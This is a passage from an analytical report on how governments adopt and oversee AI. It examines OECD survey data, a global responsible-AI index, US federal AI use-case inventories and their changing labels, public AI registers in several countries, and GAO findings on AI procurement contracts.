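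Israel was the only country to report no AI in any of the four areas that the OECD asked about (internal processes, public services, policymaking, and oversight and accountability). Yet it also reported having studied the impact of a specific AI use case. Both answers can be true if the study concerned a planned system, but they suggest that a "no" can mean several things.

A larger problem is that a country counts as a user whether it runs one chatbot or a thousand scoring systems. With 35 of 36 countries already counted, this measure can hardly rise, even if use within each government multiplies. Calculating the oversight lag requires knowing how fast the number of uses is growing, and most governments could not say how many uses they have. Only Australia, Canada and Estonia require agencies to report their AI use cases to a central list. Another ten countries have lists, but contributing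 is voluntary.

Supply and capacity both seem to matter. Almost every government has started using AI, and none of those surveyed bans generative AI outright, as the supply argument predicts. But seven countries use AI in all four areas while nine use it in only one, even though they have access to much the same products. The OECD attributes uneven use to gaps in skills and data, old computer systems, and stricter demands in sensitive work. Vaintrob found similar obstacles in the United States.

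### The checks that governments report

Far more countries have put somebody in charge of government AI than have ways of examining individual systems:

| Measure | Countries (of 36) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector | 30 | 83% |
| Central help with buying AI | 21 | 58% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 14 | 39% |
| Internal review committees | 12 | 33% |
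| Post-deployment audits | 11 | 31% |
| An open register of algorithms | 6 | 17% |

Seventeen countries reported no risk assessments, review committees or audits, and 16 of them use AI. In answer to a separate question, 30 countries reported having at least one public body that oversees or advises on AI in government. In 27 of them these bodies write procedural guidance such as codes of conduct, in 16 they enforce rules, and in seven the national audit office audits AI.

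Between the surveys, the share of countries with an oversight or advisory body rose from 73% to 83%, and the share with a transparency standard or a register rose from 21% to 31%. In percentage points, that is about as fast as AI use spread, so the low figures above don't prove that oversight is falling further behind. But the comparison leaves out risk assessments, review committees and audits, for which the Outlook gives only the later figures. It also leaves out how many systems each body can handle. Some European governments were still waiting for the EU AI Act's duties to begin, so their figures will probably rise.

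A "yes" answer can also mean less than it seems to. The OECD describes 14 countries as requiring risk assessments, but in its country table it counts "tools and/or requirements". One of the 14, Australia, was testing a draft assessment tool with 21 volunteer agencies during the survey period. It didn't make assessments compulsory until late 2025, and then only for certain uses. The OECD also counts Türkiye among the 11 countries with audits, but describes it as aiming to establish an auditing mechanism. Denmark's answers, in contrast, may understate its oversight. It reported no risk assessments, review committees or audits, yet it also reported having public bodies that carry out every listed kind of oversight, including internal auditing.

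### A wider index built on public evidence

For the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) recruited a researcher for each of 135 countries and jurisdictions to look for public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, rather than relying on governments to describe themselves. The index covers Germany and the United States but not Denmark, Finland or Sweden, because coverage depended on finding suitable researchers.

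It gives each country a score out of 100 in five equally weighted areas: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, safety, and the government's own use of AI. The score in each area is:

area score = 0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions

AI policy covers laws, strategies and guidelines, and what the government has done about them. Civil society covers the work of campaign groups and similar organisations, and their access to policymaking. Scores for enabling conditions come from existing datasets on matters such as the rule of law, cybersecurity and low-carbon energy. The index averages the scores for the five areas and deducts up to 10% if researchers found credible evidence that the government used AI in seriously harmful ways, such as mass biometric surveillance or social scoring.

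The average country scores about 35 overall and 28 on the policy indicators alone. The overall score is hard to interpret because it also counts enabling conditions. Kosovo scores zero on AI policy but gets 18.6 points, nearly all from enabling conditions, which is more than the 17 points for Uganda, which has some AI policy. The overall score is also a poor test of the narrow corridor theory, because a country with strong courts gets points for them whether or not the courts have ever dealt with an algorithm.

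The separate indicators are more useful. Researchers counted each policy area in which a country had an active framework as one case and found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases. The share was 66% in the Global North and 45% in the Global South, the index's terms for developed and developing economies.

Implementation could mean as little as holding a workshop. Seventy countries had put a framework into practice through training courses or workshops, while 28 had set up an independent oversight body (29 elsewhere in the same report) and 22 had monitoring and evaluation systems. The oversight bodies deal with AI in general, and the count doesn't show how many can examine the government's own systems. The share of cases with a lasting check on AI must therefore be well below 55%.

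Missing evidence doesn't prove that nothing happened, since an agency may review its systems without publishing anything. The index also counts the EU AI Act as an active framework in member states, although most of its duties had not yet taken effect, so some of the missing implementation was not yet required.

Few countries require their governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems. Only 18%, or 24 countries, have a framework with this requirement, while 58% have one on making AI transparent and explainable. The disclosure figure was the lowest among the 17 policy indicators, and no country in Africa or the Caribbean had such a requirement. The next lowest figure was for rules on buying AI fairly and accountably, at 26%. Governments may disclose their systems without a requirement or fail to comply with one, so the indicator does not show how many actually disclose them.

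The deduction for harmful use shows how hard it is to compare open governments with secretive ones. Researchers found evidence of harmful use in 35 countries, including Israel, which had told the OECD that it used no AI in the four areas. The index counts military AI, which the OECD's questions about administration may have missed. Without the deduction, the Netherlands, which lists more than 1,300 algorithms in a public register, would have ranked first with a score of 77.2. It and China both lost the maximum 10%, which dropped the Netherlands to fifth.

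Adams and colleagues acknowledge a possible detection bias toward open countries, because researchers can only count reported cases. They respond that they found cases in a diverse set of countries. This shows that collecting the evidence is feasible, but not that they found a similar share of the harmful uses in each country. A journalist in Amsterdam can request and publish documents with far less risk than one in Beijing.

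### Whether use and oversight grow together

The OECD's country tables can show whether governments that use AI widely also have more controls. The table below groups the 36 countries by how many areas they use AI in, and counts how many of three controls they report: risk assessments, review committees and audits.

| Areas in which the government uses AI | Countries | Average number of controls | Countries with no controls |
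|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Three | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Two | 11 | 1.1 | 6 |
| One or none | 10 | 0.2 | 8 |

Countries that use AI in the most areas report by far the most controls. The pattern holds even after excluding one of the four areas, the use of AI for oversight itself, which might favour governments that already care about oversight. The 12 countries that use AI in all three remaining areas average 1.8 controls, compared with 0.6 for the other 24.

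The countries with the most controls on government AI have not held back from adopting it, which counts against the view that oversight mainly gets in the way. This pattern is consistent with Régis and colleagues' claim that oversight sustains adoption, with Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that a strong state and strong checks develop together, and with the simpler possibility that governments write rules once they have something to regulate.

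General competence could explain the pattern just as well, since well-run governments tend to have both AI and strong checks. The OECD also rates governments from 0 to 1 on its Digital Government Index, which covers things like data sharing and online services. Countries with at least one of the three controls average 0.75 on this index, and countries with none average 0.64. The seven broadest users of AI average 0.79. (A few of the index's questions concern AI, so the comparison is slightly circular.)

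The same officials answered the questions about AI use and the questions about controls. An official keen to show progress may say "yes" to both, and one short of time may leave both undocumented. Either habit would make use and oversight look linked in the answers even if they aren't linked in the agencies.

The two surveys can't show whether countries adopted AI or controls first. Of the seven countries that started reporting internal use of AI after 2023, five (Ireland, Japan, Latvia, Norway and Portugal) had at least one control by the later survey, while Belgium and Poland had none. The tables don't date the controls, so Norway's risk assessments could have reassured officials who then bought AI, or could have been a response to AI that agencies had already bought. Comparing AI use before and after each control was introduced would require those dates.

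Even with the dates, such a comparison would count rules without showing whether they worked. A risk assessment that stops a bad fraud model would count the same as one an official copies from the last project. Most governments lack this information themselves. About a quarter of the surveyed countries have measured the effects of any AI use case, although half said that evidence of likely savings guides their decisions to adopt AI.

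### When failures don't become public

Researchers could compare outcomes by counting AI failures, but they can only count those that become public, and a capable administration might be good at keeping failures quiet. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that AI could make failures more likely to stay hidden, and tests the idea on ten rich democracies.

The argument starts from imperial China, where emperors had the final say but could not read every report from a huge territory, so the officials who handled the documents gained power over the decisions. Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports reached the emperor quickly and which had to wait, so they could influence his decisions without forging anything. Under the Qin, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer at court and called it a horse, then had officials prosecuted for calling it a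 deer. After that, few people were likely to bring the emperor bad news.

Niu thinks that AI systems which find, rank and summarise documents could occupy the same position. A minister who receives a polished draft still signs it and keeps the formal authority, but the system shapes the decision because checking what it left out would take far longer than approving the draft. The administration then absorbs mistakes internally, and fewer become public controversies that somebody has to answer for.

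If so, countries should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures as their administrations become more digital. Niu tests this with data for 2016 to 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents from press reports and other public sources, has any entry for a country in a given year. The main explanatory variable is the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates a government's digital services from 0 to 1. In simplified form, the model is:

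any incident this year = country effect + b × last year's online services score + time trend + controls

The country effect removes fixed differences between countries, such as how active the press is, so the estimate is based on changes within each country. The controls include income, urbanisation and high-technology exports.

Niu estimates b at −1.004, which means that when a country's online services score rises by 0.1, its chance of having any recorded incident the following year is about 10 percentage points lower. The standard error is 0.498, so the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. With only ten countries, the 95% confidence interval for b runs from about −2.1 to +0.1, or from a 21-point fall in the chance of an incident to a 1-point rise for each 0.1 increase in the score.

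A second version of the test, a conditional logit, does give a result that is significant at the 5% level. But it can only use countries that had an incident in some years and none in others, which leaves six countries and 48 observations. With so few countries, the usual standard errors tend to make results look more certain than they are.

The main test has 80 observations, but many contain no new value for the most important variable because the United Nations publishes its index only every two years. The model also uses a straight-line time trend, although AI incidents became much more common after chatbots spread in late 2022. If a country's online services score levelled off around then, the model could wrongly link the rise in incidents to that levelling off.

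The outcome is also a poor match for the theory because the database includes failures of private products, such as scams and fake videos. Better government services, such as online tax forms, seem unlikely to reduce news reports of those failures. A fairer test would use only failures in government systems, though ten countries might not have enough of them to analyse.

Niu calls the study a "plausibility probe" and concedes that it cannot rule out that digitally advanced governments have fewer recorded failures because they make fewer mistakes or fix them early. The paper's one piece of evidence against this explanation is that digital services had no clear link to the number of incidents per person. Niu interprets this as a sign that digitisation keeps failures out of public view but does not make them rarer once they surface. Niu describes this as a test of years in which an incident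 occurred, but the results list all 80 observations, which must include years without any, so the test doesn't isolate what it is meant to. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a real improvement in safety.

Niu also points to Australia and the Netherlands, which had high ratings for digital government but whose automated systems harmed benefit claimants for years before the scandals broke. These cases show that serious failures can stay hidden for a long time in a highly digital state. They don't show how often this happens, because Niu chose them after the failures had come to light.

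Fewer recorded incidents are therefore weak evidence that a government uses AI safely, and even weaker evidence that it conceals its mistakes. To tell which is true, someone would have to examine a random sample of decisions from governments with few reported failures, instead of waiting for complaints. The sample should contain few errors if those governments are safer, but about as many as anywhere else if their errors just go unreported more often.

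## What public inventories of government AI show over time

An inventory counts individual AI systems, unlike the OECD's survey, and the US federal inventory is the best long record. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, counted 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The total tripled in the first year and rose by 69% in the second, a compound average of about 126% a year.

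The Biden administration's first list for 2024 had about 1,700 entries, FedScoop reported, and the total later rose to 2,133 because several agencies had struggled to meet the deadline. Some news reports said that the 2025 total was more than double the previous year's, probably because they used the early 2024 figure.

### How much of the growth is real

NASA listed 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the increase did not reflect a major change in actual use. The agency had begun to include research and development projects that it used to leave out. The Energy Department's list more than quadrupled, to 340. The department had attributed a 2023 increase to clearer rules on what counts as research, and its total fell the following year, so some of the latest increase may also come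 from changes in reporting.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Without NASA and Energy | about 2,036 | 2,846 | about 40% |

Nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, but they account for little of that year's rise. Brookings counts 13 large agencies (more than 15,000 employees) in both the 2023 and 2025 lists, so the nine were presumably small or midsize. Brookings's percentages imply that small and midsize agencies together added only about 200 of the 1,478 extra entries.

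Agencies reporting for the first time mattered more in 2024, when the number of reporting agencies roughly doubled from 21. Small and midsize agencies listed about 660 uses that year, so first-time reporters could account for almost half of the 1,423 entries added. Some agencies were also catching up on earlier reporting, since GAO had told 15 of them to correct their previous lists. The tripling of entries is therefore not a reliable measure of how fast agencies were adopting AI.

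Other rule changes held the count down. In 2024 an agency could list a common commercial use, such as summarising long reports, as a separate entry. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) moved 20 such tasks to a different form, where an agency reports each one once for the whole organisation. The count of 3,611 entries excludes that form, although it covers the AI that most civil servants are likely to encounter. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies that reported on the form named Microsoft Copilot. Eric Ueland, an OMB official, told a conference that more than three-quarters of the major agencies had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

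The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic and applied research. Agencies can withhold a use from the public list for reasons that public-records law allows. OMB forbids them from withholding one to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but a reader can't check whether they obey. Brookings adds that the lists don't account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting unit that Trump set up in 2025.

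Not every inventory entry is a working system. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage Brookings could determine were pilots or still in development. About 9% of the 2025 entries were retired systems, which OMB requires agencies to list one last time.

Das and colleagues traced 1,332 AI uses from the 2024 inventory to the 2025 inventory, which shows what became of agencies' plans. Of the 543 uses in development in 2024, agencies had put 75 into operation and retired 128 by 2025. Some working systems also closed, and the number in operation among all 1,332 fell from 584 to 579. Any increase in working systems across the whole inventory must have come from entries that could not be matched to the 2024 inventory, some of which are surely old systems under new names.

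With a two-year lag, the earlier formula gives coverage of 35% at 69% growth and 51% at 40% growth. How two agencies chose to count their research projects therefore makes a large difference to how far behind oversight seems to be.

### Growth under two presidents

The federal AI inventory grew under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, even though the rules changed between them, so its growth didn't depend on one president or one set of safeguards. It may still depend on encouragement, because both presidents wanted agencies to use more AI. Technologists told Brookings that White House directives under both presidents had often given them cover to experiment. The inventory doesn't show whether adoption would have continued under a president who tried to slow it.

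Federal job adverts asking for AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, then fell when the second Trump administration cut the workforce. Agencies still listed many more AI uses in 2025, which suggests that a shortage of specialists doesn't stop agencies from starting projects, though it may affect which agencies start them. Large agencies' lists grew by about 85% between 2024 and 2025 (58% without NASA), compared with roughly 31% for small and midsize agencies. Brookings thinks that uneven resources and differences in mission could each explain part of this gap.

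As suggested earlier, a better test of policy is to compare uses that carry heavy duties with uses that don't. Agencies listed 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024 and 445 high-impact uses in 2025, a rise of 27%. All other entries rose by 78%, or by about 55% excluding NASA. Among the 1,332 uses that Das and colleagues traced, the number in the sensitive category fell from 272 to 249.

This is consistent with the view that oversight hinders adoption, but there are two other explanations. OMB narrowed the category in the same year, so fewer uses qualified. Much of the new AI is also used for office work, such as drafting and coding, that would have been outside the category under either president. The comparison would be much stronger if OMB had kept the definition fixed and changed only the duties.

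### What agencies use AI for

Five large agencies account for more than half of all entries. The table shows the share of each agency's entries that support one of its main missions. Brookings reports the counts and shares, and the totals are calculated from them.

| Agency | Uses listed in 2025 | Mission | Uses for that mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | about 445 | Health and medical | 89 (20%) |
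| Veterans Affairs | about 370 | Health and medical | 166 (45%) |
| Justice | about 315 | Law enforcement | 170 (54%) |
| Homeland Security | about 240 | Law enforcement | 86 (36%) |
| Social Security Administration | about 33 | Services and benefits | 17 (52%) |

The number of entries in an agency's inventory is a poor guide to how many people its systems affect. Social Security's list is less than a tenth as long as NASA's, but it includes a model that picks out disability claims likely to succeed so that staff can decide them quickly. Other models flag decisions with a high chance of error. NASA's entries made science the most common category in the whole inventory, ahead of administration, IT, law enforcement and health. NASA's *AI Inventory* (2026) describes many of the agency's activities as still in formulation or development.

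The kind of AI varies with the work, and many of the systems that can do the most harm are not chatbots. Das and colleagues found that generative AI made up 58% of both IT and human-resources entries, while older machine-learning methods made up 70% of science entries. Computer vision was most common in health (28%), where it is used to read scans, and in law enforcement (24%), where it is used to match faces.

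When agencies describe the benefits they expect from AI, they mention efficiency far more often than accuracy or fairness. Das and colleagues searched 2,821 of these descriptions for keywords and found terms for saving time, money or effort in 45% of them. Terms for accuracy or consistency appeared in 15%, and terms for fairness in 13 descriptions, or 0.5%. A keyword search misses benefits described in other words, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

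The purposes of these systems reflect policy more clearly than their number does. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, nearly doubled its list between July 2025 and January 2026, during the administration's immigration campaign. FedScoop (2026) reported that ICE accounted for much of the 37% rise at Homeland Security. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) noted extensive use of facial recognition and other biometric tools at ICE and at Customs and Border Protection. At Health and Human Services, one office listed two tools that search grants and job descriptions for conflicts with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. A president who opposed those orders would not have needed such tools, though the same models could have been used for other purposes.

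### Following one system through three lists

An inventory would be more useful if an overseer could follow a system over time and see whether its safeguards improved. The federal files make this hard because the 2024 file has no identification numbers, the 2023 and 2025 files use different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries have no number. Das and colleagues had to match entries by name and description.

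They compared entries only within the same agency. First, a program linked entries whose titles matched, ignoring differences such as capitalization and the word "AI". If an agency had used a title twice, the program also compared the bureaus. It also linked long titles when one began with the other, since agencies often add a nickname in brackets. These rules produced 1,162 links between the 2024 and 2025 inventories.

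The program then gave every remaining pair a similarity score, S:

S = 0.72 × title similarity + 0.20 × description similarity + 0.08 × bureau similarity

Each similarity score runs from 0 to 1. An algorithm chose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest combined score, and one of the researchers read the 186 pairs that passed a threshold. The researcher accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored 0.51, as the same system, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48. The researcher accepted 170 pairs in all, which brought the total to 1,332.

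That is 62% of the 2024 list. Only 254 of the 710 entries from 2023 had a match in 2024, and 150 uses appeared in all three years. An unmatched entry may be a system that an agency dropped, renamed, split or merged with another. Most matches are based on identical titles, so false matches should be rare, and missed matches are the greater concern.

Das and colleagues compare the result to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped clean and written over. They describe three ways a new list replaces the old account of a system.

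OMB has changed the questions it asks agencies about their AI systems. Its public inventory file had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. In 2025 OMB began asking whether a high-impact system had a fail-safe and whether its operators had training. It stopped asking whether a system could act without direct human involvement, how the agency told people about it, and whether they could opt out. It also dropped a question about documentation, to which only 17% of the 2024 entries had reported a complete set. The shorter form did get more replies, with blank answers about who had developed a system falling from about a fifth of those required to under 3%.

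Inventories also change when agencies reclassify systems. Agencies must report on testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact systems in operation, so an agency that removes the high-impact label from a system no longer has to report this information.

Finally, agencies overwrite their own answers. To exclude the effect of rule changes, Das and colleagues compared only answers that OMB had required in both years. Two agencies accounted for nearly all the change on four such questions, which covered a system's developer, data, use of personal information and security approval. The Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, having left many blank the year before. Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of the answers that disappeared.

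Some of the lost answers concerned the Care Assessment Needs Score, a Veterans Affairs model. In 2024 the department listed the medical and social data behind the score and named race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among its inputs. In 2025 it left those questions blank, though nothing indicates that the model had changed.

A completed answer can also hide a change. ICE's "Hurricane Score" rated from one to five how likely a person in immigration proceedings was to abscond. In 2024 ICE named both false positives and bias as risks, and described a way to contest the outcome. In 2025 it named only false positives, said the law precluded an appeal, and no longer listed country of origin as an input. ICE didn't explain these differences, so a reader can't tell whether it had changed the score or only the description.

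### Systems that lost their sensitive label

Of the 272 traced uses that agencies had rated rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 228 became high-impact in 2025. Only 9% of uses rated as affecting both rights and safety lost their sensitive label, compared with 24% of those rated as affecting rights alone. Another 13 uses became high-impact in 2025 after agencies had rated them as affecting neither rights nor safety.

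OMB required a written justification for 16 of the 44, which agencies classified as "presumed high-impact but not high-impact". It did not require one for the other 28, which agencies classified simply as not high-impact, and agencies gave no justification for 18 of those.

The required justifications are also often thin. In the 2025 list, agencies gave 109 justifications for the "presumed" category, using only 69 different texts. All 32 from the Justice Department used the same sentence, which restated OMB's definition. One of them covered LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool that the department had earlier rated rights-impacting while describing its outputs in the same words. Homeland Security gave more specific reasons for some systems, such as that a match could serve only as an investigative lead or that travellers could decline a face scan. These are real limits, though an investigative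 lead can still result in agents visiting someone's home.

Two parts of the same department could also classify the same tool differently. PATTERN scores federal prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Bureau of Prisons listed it in 2025 as not high-impact, while the Justice Department's grant-making office listed it as high-impact.

Some of the downgrades may be correct, because it is hard to say whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision when a person reads it along with other evidence. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden memo, told FedScoop that this wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision process at all. That test would cover many more systems, including some that barely affect the outcome.

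Brookings traced 207 sensitive uses, of which 175 kept a sensitive label and 32 lost it. Das and colleagues traced 272. Brookings matched entries by agency and name, while Das and colleagues also linked entries whose names had changed, which added uses that a name match would miss. The two teams may also have treated blank or unusual classifications differently. The share that kept the label was nearly the same, at 85% for Brookings and 84% for Das and colleagues, so the finding doesn't depend on the matching method. Neither team could determine what happened to the uses it failed to trace, which for Das and colleagues were about 79 of the 351 sensitive uses on the 2024 list.

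### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

The inventories agencies published a few months before the 3 April 2026 deadline suggested that many agencies weren't ready for it. Brookings found that over 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established operator training for only 18% of these uses.

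A blank field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, and one department accounted for many of the blanks. Das and colleagues' figures imply that about 227 high-impact uses were in operation and that at least 190 of them had incomplete entries. Veterans Affairs had left the question about potential harm blank for 94. Around the deadline, it filled in the safeguard fields for 90 uses and moved four others out of operation or back into development, according to FedScoop. If nothing else had changed, this update would have cut the incomplete share to under half.

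FedScoop compared what other agencies told it with what they had published:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from records; all safeguards in place, according to the department |
| NASA | One high-impact use; monitoring plan unfinished and no independent review |
| State | Two high-impact uses with some safeguards but no information about appeals; a third retired |
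| Energy | Two Microsoft Copilot tools relabelled as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | A records system relabelled; one deployed high-impact use still short of the requirements |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated list |

NASA had told FedScoop that its system had the proper guardrails, but its own list showed that two were unfinished. Energy's relabelling looks reasonable if the Copilot tools did ordinary office work. But agencies were reducing the number of systems covered while adding safeguards, and readers can't tell the two apart from a count of compliant systems.

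An agency that couldn't meet a requirement could still keep its system running under a waiver. It had to publish its waivers by the same deadline, though for secret systems it only had to publish how many there were. FedScoop found that most lists didn't mention waivers. The one waiver it described let the Energy Department skip independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the department didn't class as high-impact. If FedScoop's account is complete, agencies that missed the deadline mostly did so without claiming an exception.

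Extensions are harder to track. In its *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), OMB told agencies to report extensions as well as waivers, and that year's inventory included a question about them. OMB dropped the question in 2025, and its new reporting rules provide only for waivers, so an agency that needed more time had nowhere to report it.

Homeland Security, which had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, published its update in July. It had been through a long partial shutdown, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this didn't excuse missing the deadline. The department had filled in most of the safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It had also retired two high-impact ICE tools: the Hurricane Score, in use since 2019, and a résumé screener only a few months old. It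 gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the deadline prompted the decisions.

Other changes left the public with less information. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted its earlier descriptions of the safeguards. ICE moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status, where looser rules apply, and removed its safeguard fields, all of which had been marked "in progress". The update also gave June 2025 as the start date for an ICE translation tool used in immigration interviews. The January list had described that tool as in development, so it had been in use for about a year before the public could learn that it was.

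The rules have loosened further since then. In August, the government's personnel office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal*). The next month, an inspector general told the Small Business Administration, which had listed no high-impact uses, to classify its systems better (Bracken 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). In October, Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI policy, including the list of prohibited uses (Wilkinson 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*).

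### Registers in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems on it, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. As in the United States, many were not yet in use, with 44% in development and 39% in production. The government had built 43% itself and bought 38% from vendors, most often Microsoft.

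The study classed 86% of the systems as internal tools for efficiency, but staff can use an internal tool to make decisions about people outside the agency. Canada's border agency, for instance, has a search system that draws on 28 banks of personal information to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The register rarely includes information on how officers learn to interpret such results or when they should overrule them. Canada does require a separate impact assessment for automated decision systems, so a gap in the register doesn't mean that nobody has considered the risk.

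The Canadian register has only one edition, so it can't yet show growth. A second is due by the end of 2026 and will replace the first. Das and colleagues expect the American problems to recur unless Canada gives each system a permanent number and records what it changes. They cite research on two German registers that keep no earlier versions and don't require agencies to update their entries.

Britain publishes a record for each tool under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, including one for a chatbot at its science and technology department. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the British and Chinese registers and finds that, besides informing the public, a register can help regulators coordinate or approve a system before release, depending on its design. A blank field can delay a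 system if officials can refuse approval, but an agency may leave the field blank and carry on if the register only informs the public.

The Dutch register has more than 1,300 entries, far more than Canada's, but it lists algorithms in general, and many algorithms are not AI. Dutch open-government law also gives people a basis for requesting information about automated decisions, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, so a researcher can ask for what an entry omits. Studies reviewed by Das and colleagues found that Dutch organisations disclosed selectively and managed their registers in very different ways.

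*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records from inventories covering 72 countries. Most inventories have fields for a basic description of a system, but few have fields for risks, appeals, legal authority or outside evaluation. Inventories of the same jurisdiction overlap only partly, so even a careful count from one of them will miss systems that another government office has disclosed.

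## What contracts and purchasing disputes show about who sets the direction

By the time an agency lists an AI system in its inventory, it has often signed a contract that settles who may test the model, how the agency may use it and who owns the data. Inventories rarely include these terms, but GAO's auditors can read the contracts. Court records from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also document months of negotiations.

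### Thirteen purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases made through 44 contracts and other agreements, which agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025. The Defense Department made four of the purchases, Homeland Security made four, Veterans Affairs made three, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, made two.

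GAO's auditors found civilian cases by searching public inventories and news reports, and military ones in a classified list of more than 200 activities. They then picked a mix of custom and off-the-shelf systems that were at different stages and affected the public in different ways. Because the auditors picked the cases deliberately, the sample can show how purchases go wrong but not how often. GAO also chose Defense and Homeland Security partly because they were relatively experienced at buying AI, so other agencies may well do worse.

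Vendors suggested some of the AI that agencies adopted. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. Getting AI this way is fast, but the contract may contain no terms about AI, which leaves the agency with less protection if costs rise or the model becomes less accurate. An agency that writes its own requirements first can include such terms, but it waits longer. Officials at Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that at this pace what agencies buy is no longer innovative.

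Most of the contracts were for services, not products. A product is software the agency can keep using as it is, while a service depends on the vendor to run and maintain it. GAO found that a service is often the better choice because models need continuous checking, and officials on some of the most sophisticated projects said the vendor's service mattered more than its algorithm. But a vendor that runs the system can also change it while the agency is using it.

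GAO grouped the agencies' difficulties into six areas:

| Problem area | Example |
|---|---|
| Too few technical experts | Veterans Affairs struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor for its benefit-claims system |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a model's damage assessments with state and federal partners |
| Slow purchasing | FEMA used an existing contract to meet a deadline, and so could not require the vendor to test a planning tool after the award |
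| Vague requirements | Officials could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables on Maven, which picks out potential military targets in images |
| Testing | Officials at the government's standards institute said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet |
| Price | A vendor proposed licence fees of about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, or over $500 million a year in total; the Army refused |

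The auditors kept only problems that most of the agencies they interviewed had raised, then confirmed that all the agencies had faced each one. The list therefore leaves out problems that only one agency faced, and it doesn't rank the six problems it includes.

None of the four agencies required staff to record lessons from buying AI. Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve enough on what the department already had. Nobody wrote down the lessons, although the department was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that the damage model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling and told the vendor, but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract. FEMA then renewed the contract for a year, and had retired the tool by February 2026.

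Maven's staff learned from experience by giving small contracts to several vendors before committing to larger ones, and by writing more specific requirements each time. Other agencies couldn't easily benefit from what they learned. Officials at all four agencies told GAO they had to work out how to buy AI on their own, and the agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to collect lessons systematically and share them.

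### What an auditor needs from a contract

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), OMB memo M-25-22, told agencies to deal with many of these problems before signing a contract. An agency must bring together experts from different offices, judge early whether a use is likely to be high-impact, and tell vendors what documents it will need from them. It must also test competing products as far as practicable.

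The memo applies to purchases that agencies advertised from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that they renew after that date. GAO sampled only older contracts, so its review shows why agencies needed such rules but can't show whether the rules work.

Five kinds of contract term matter most to somebody who checks the system later:

| Term | What M-25-22 says | What an auditor loses without it |
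|---|---|---|
| Testing rights | Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly; the vendor should not have access to the test data | An error rate that does not come from the vendor |
| Data rights | Contracts must state who owns what, and agencies must plan for continued access to the parts needed to run and monitor the system | The material needed to rerun old cases, or permission to share it |
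| Logs | No specific requirement; the memo encourages agencies to get documentation for tracking performance | The means to reconstruct one person's case |
| Notice of changes | Agencies should consider requiring notice before a vendor adds AI features | Knowledge of which version produced a result |
| Exit | Contracts must reduce lock-in, for example through portable data and rights to code written under the contract | A remedy the agency can afford |

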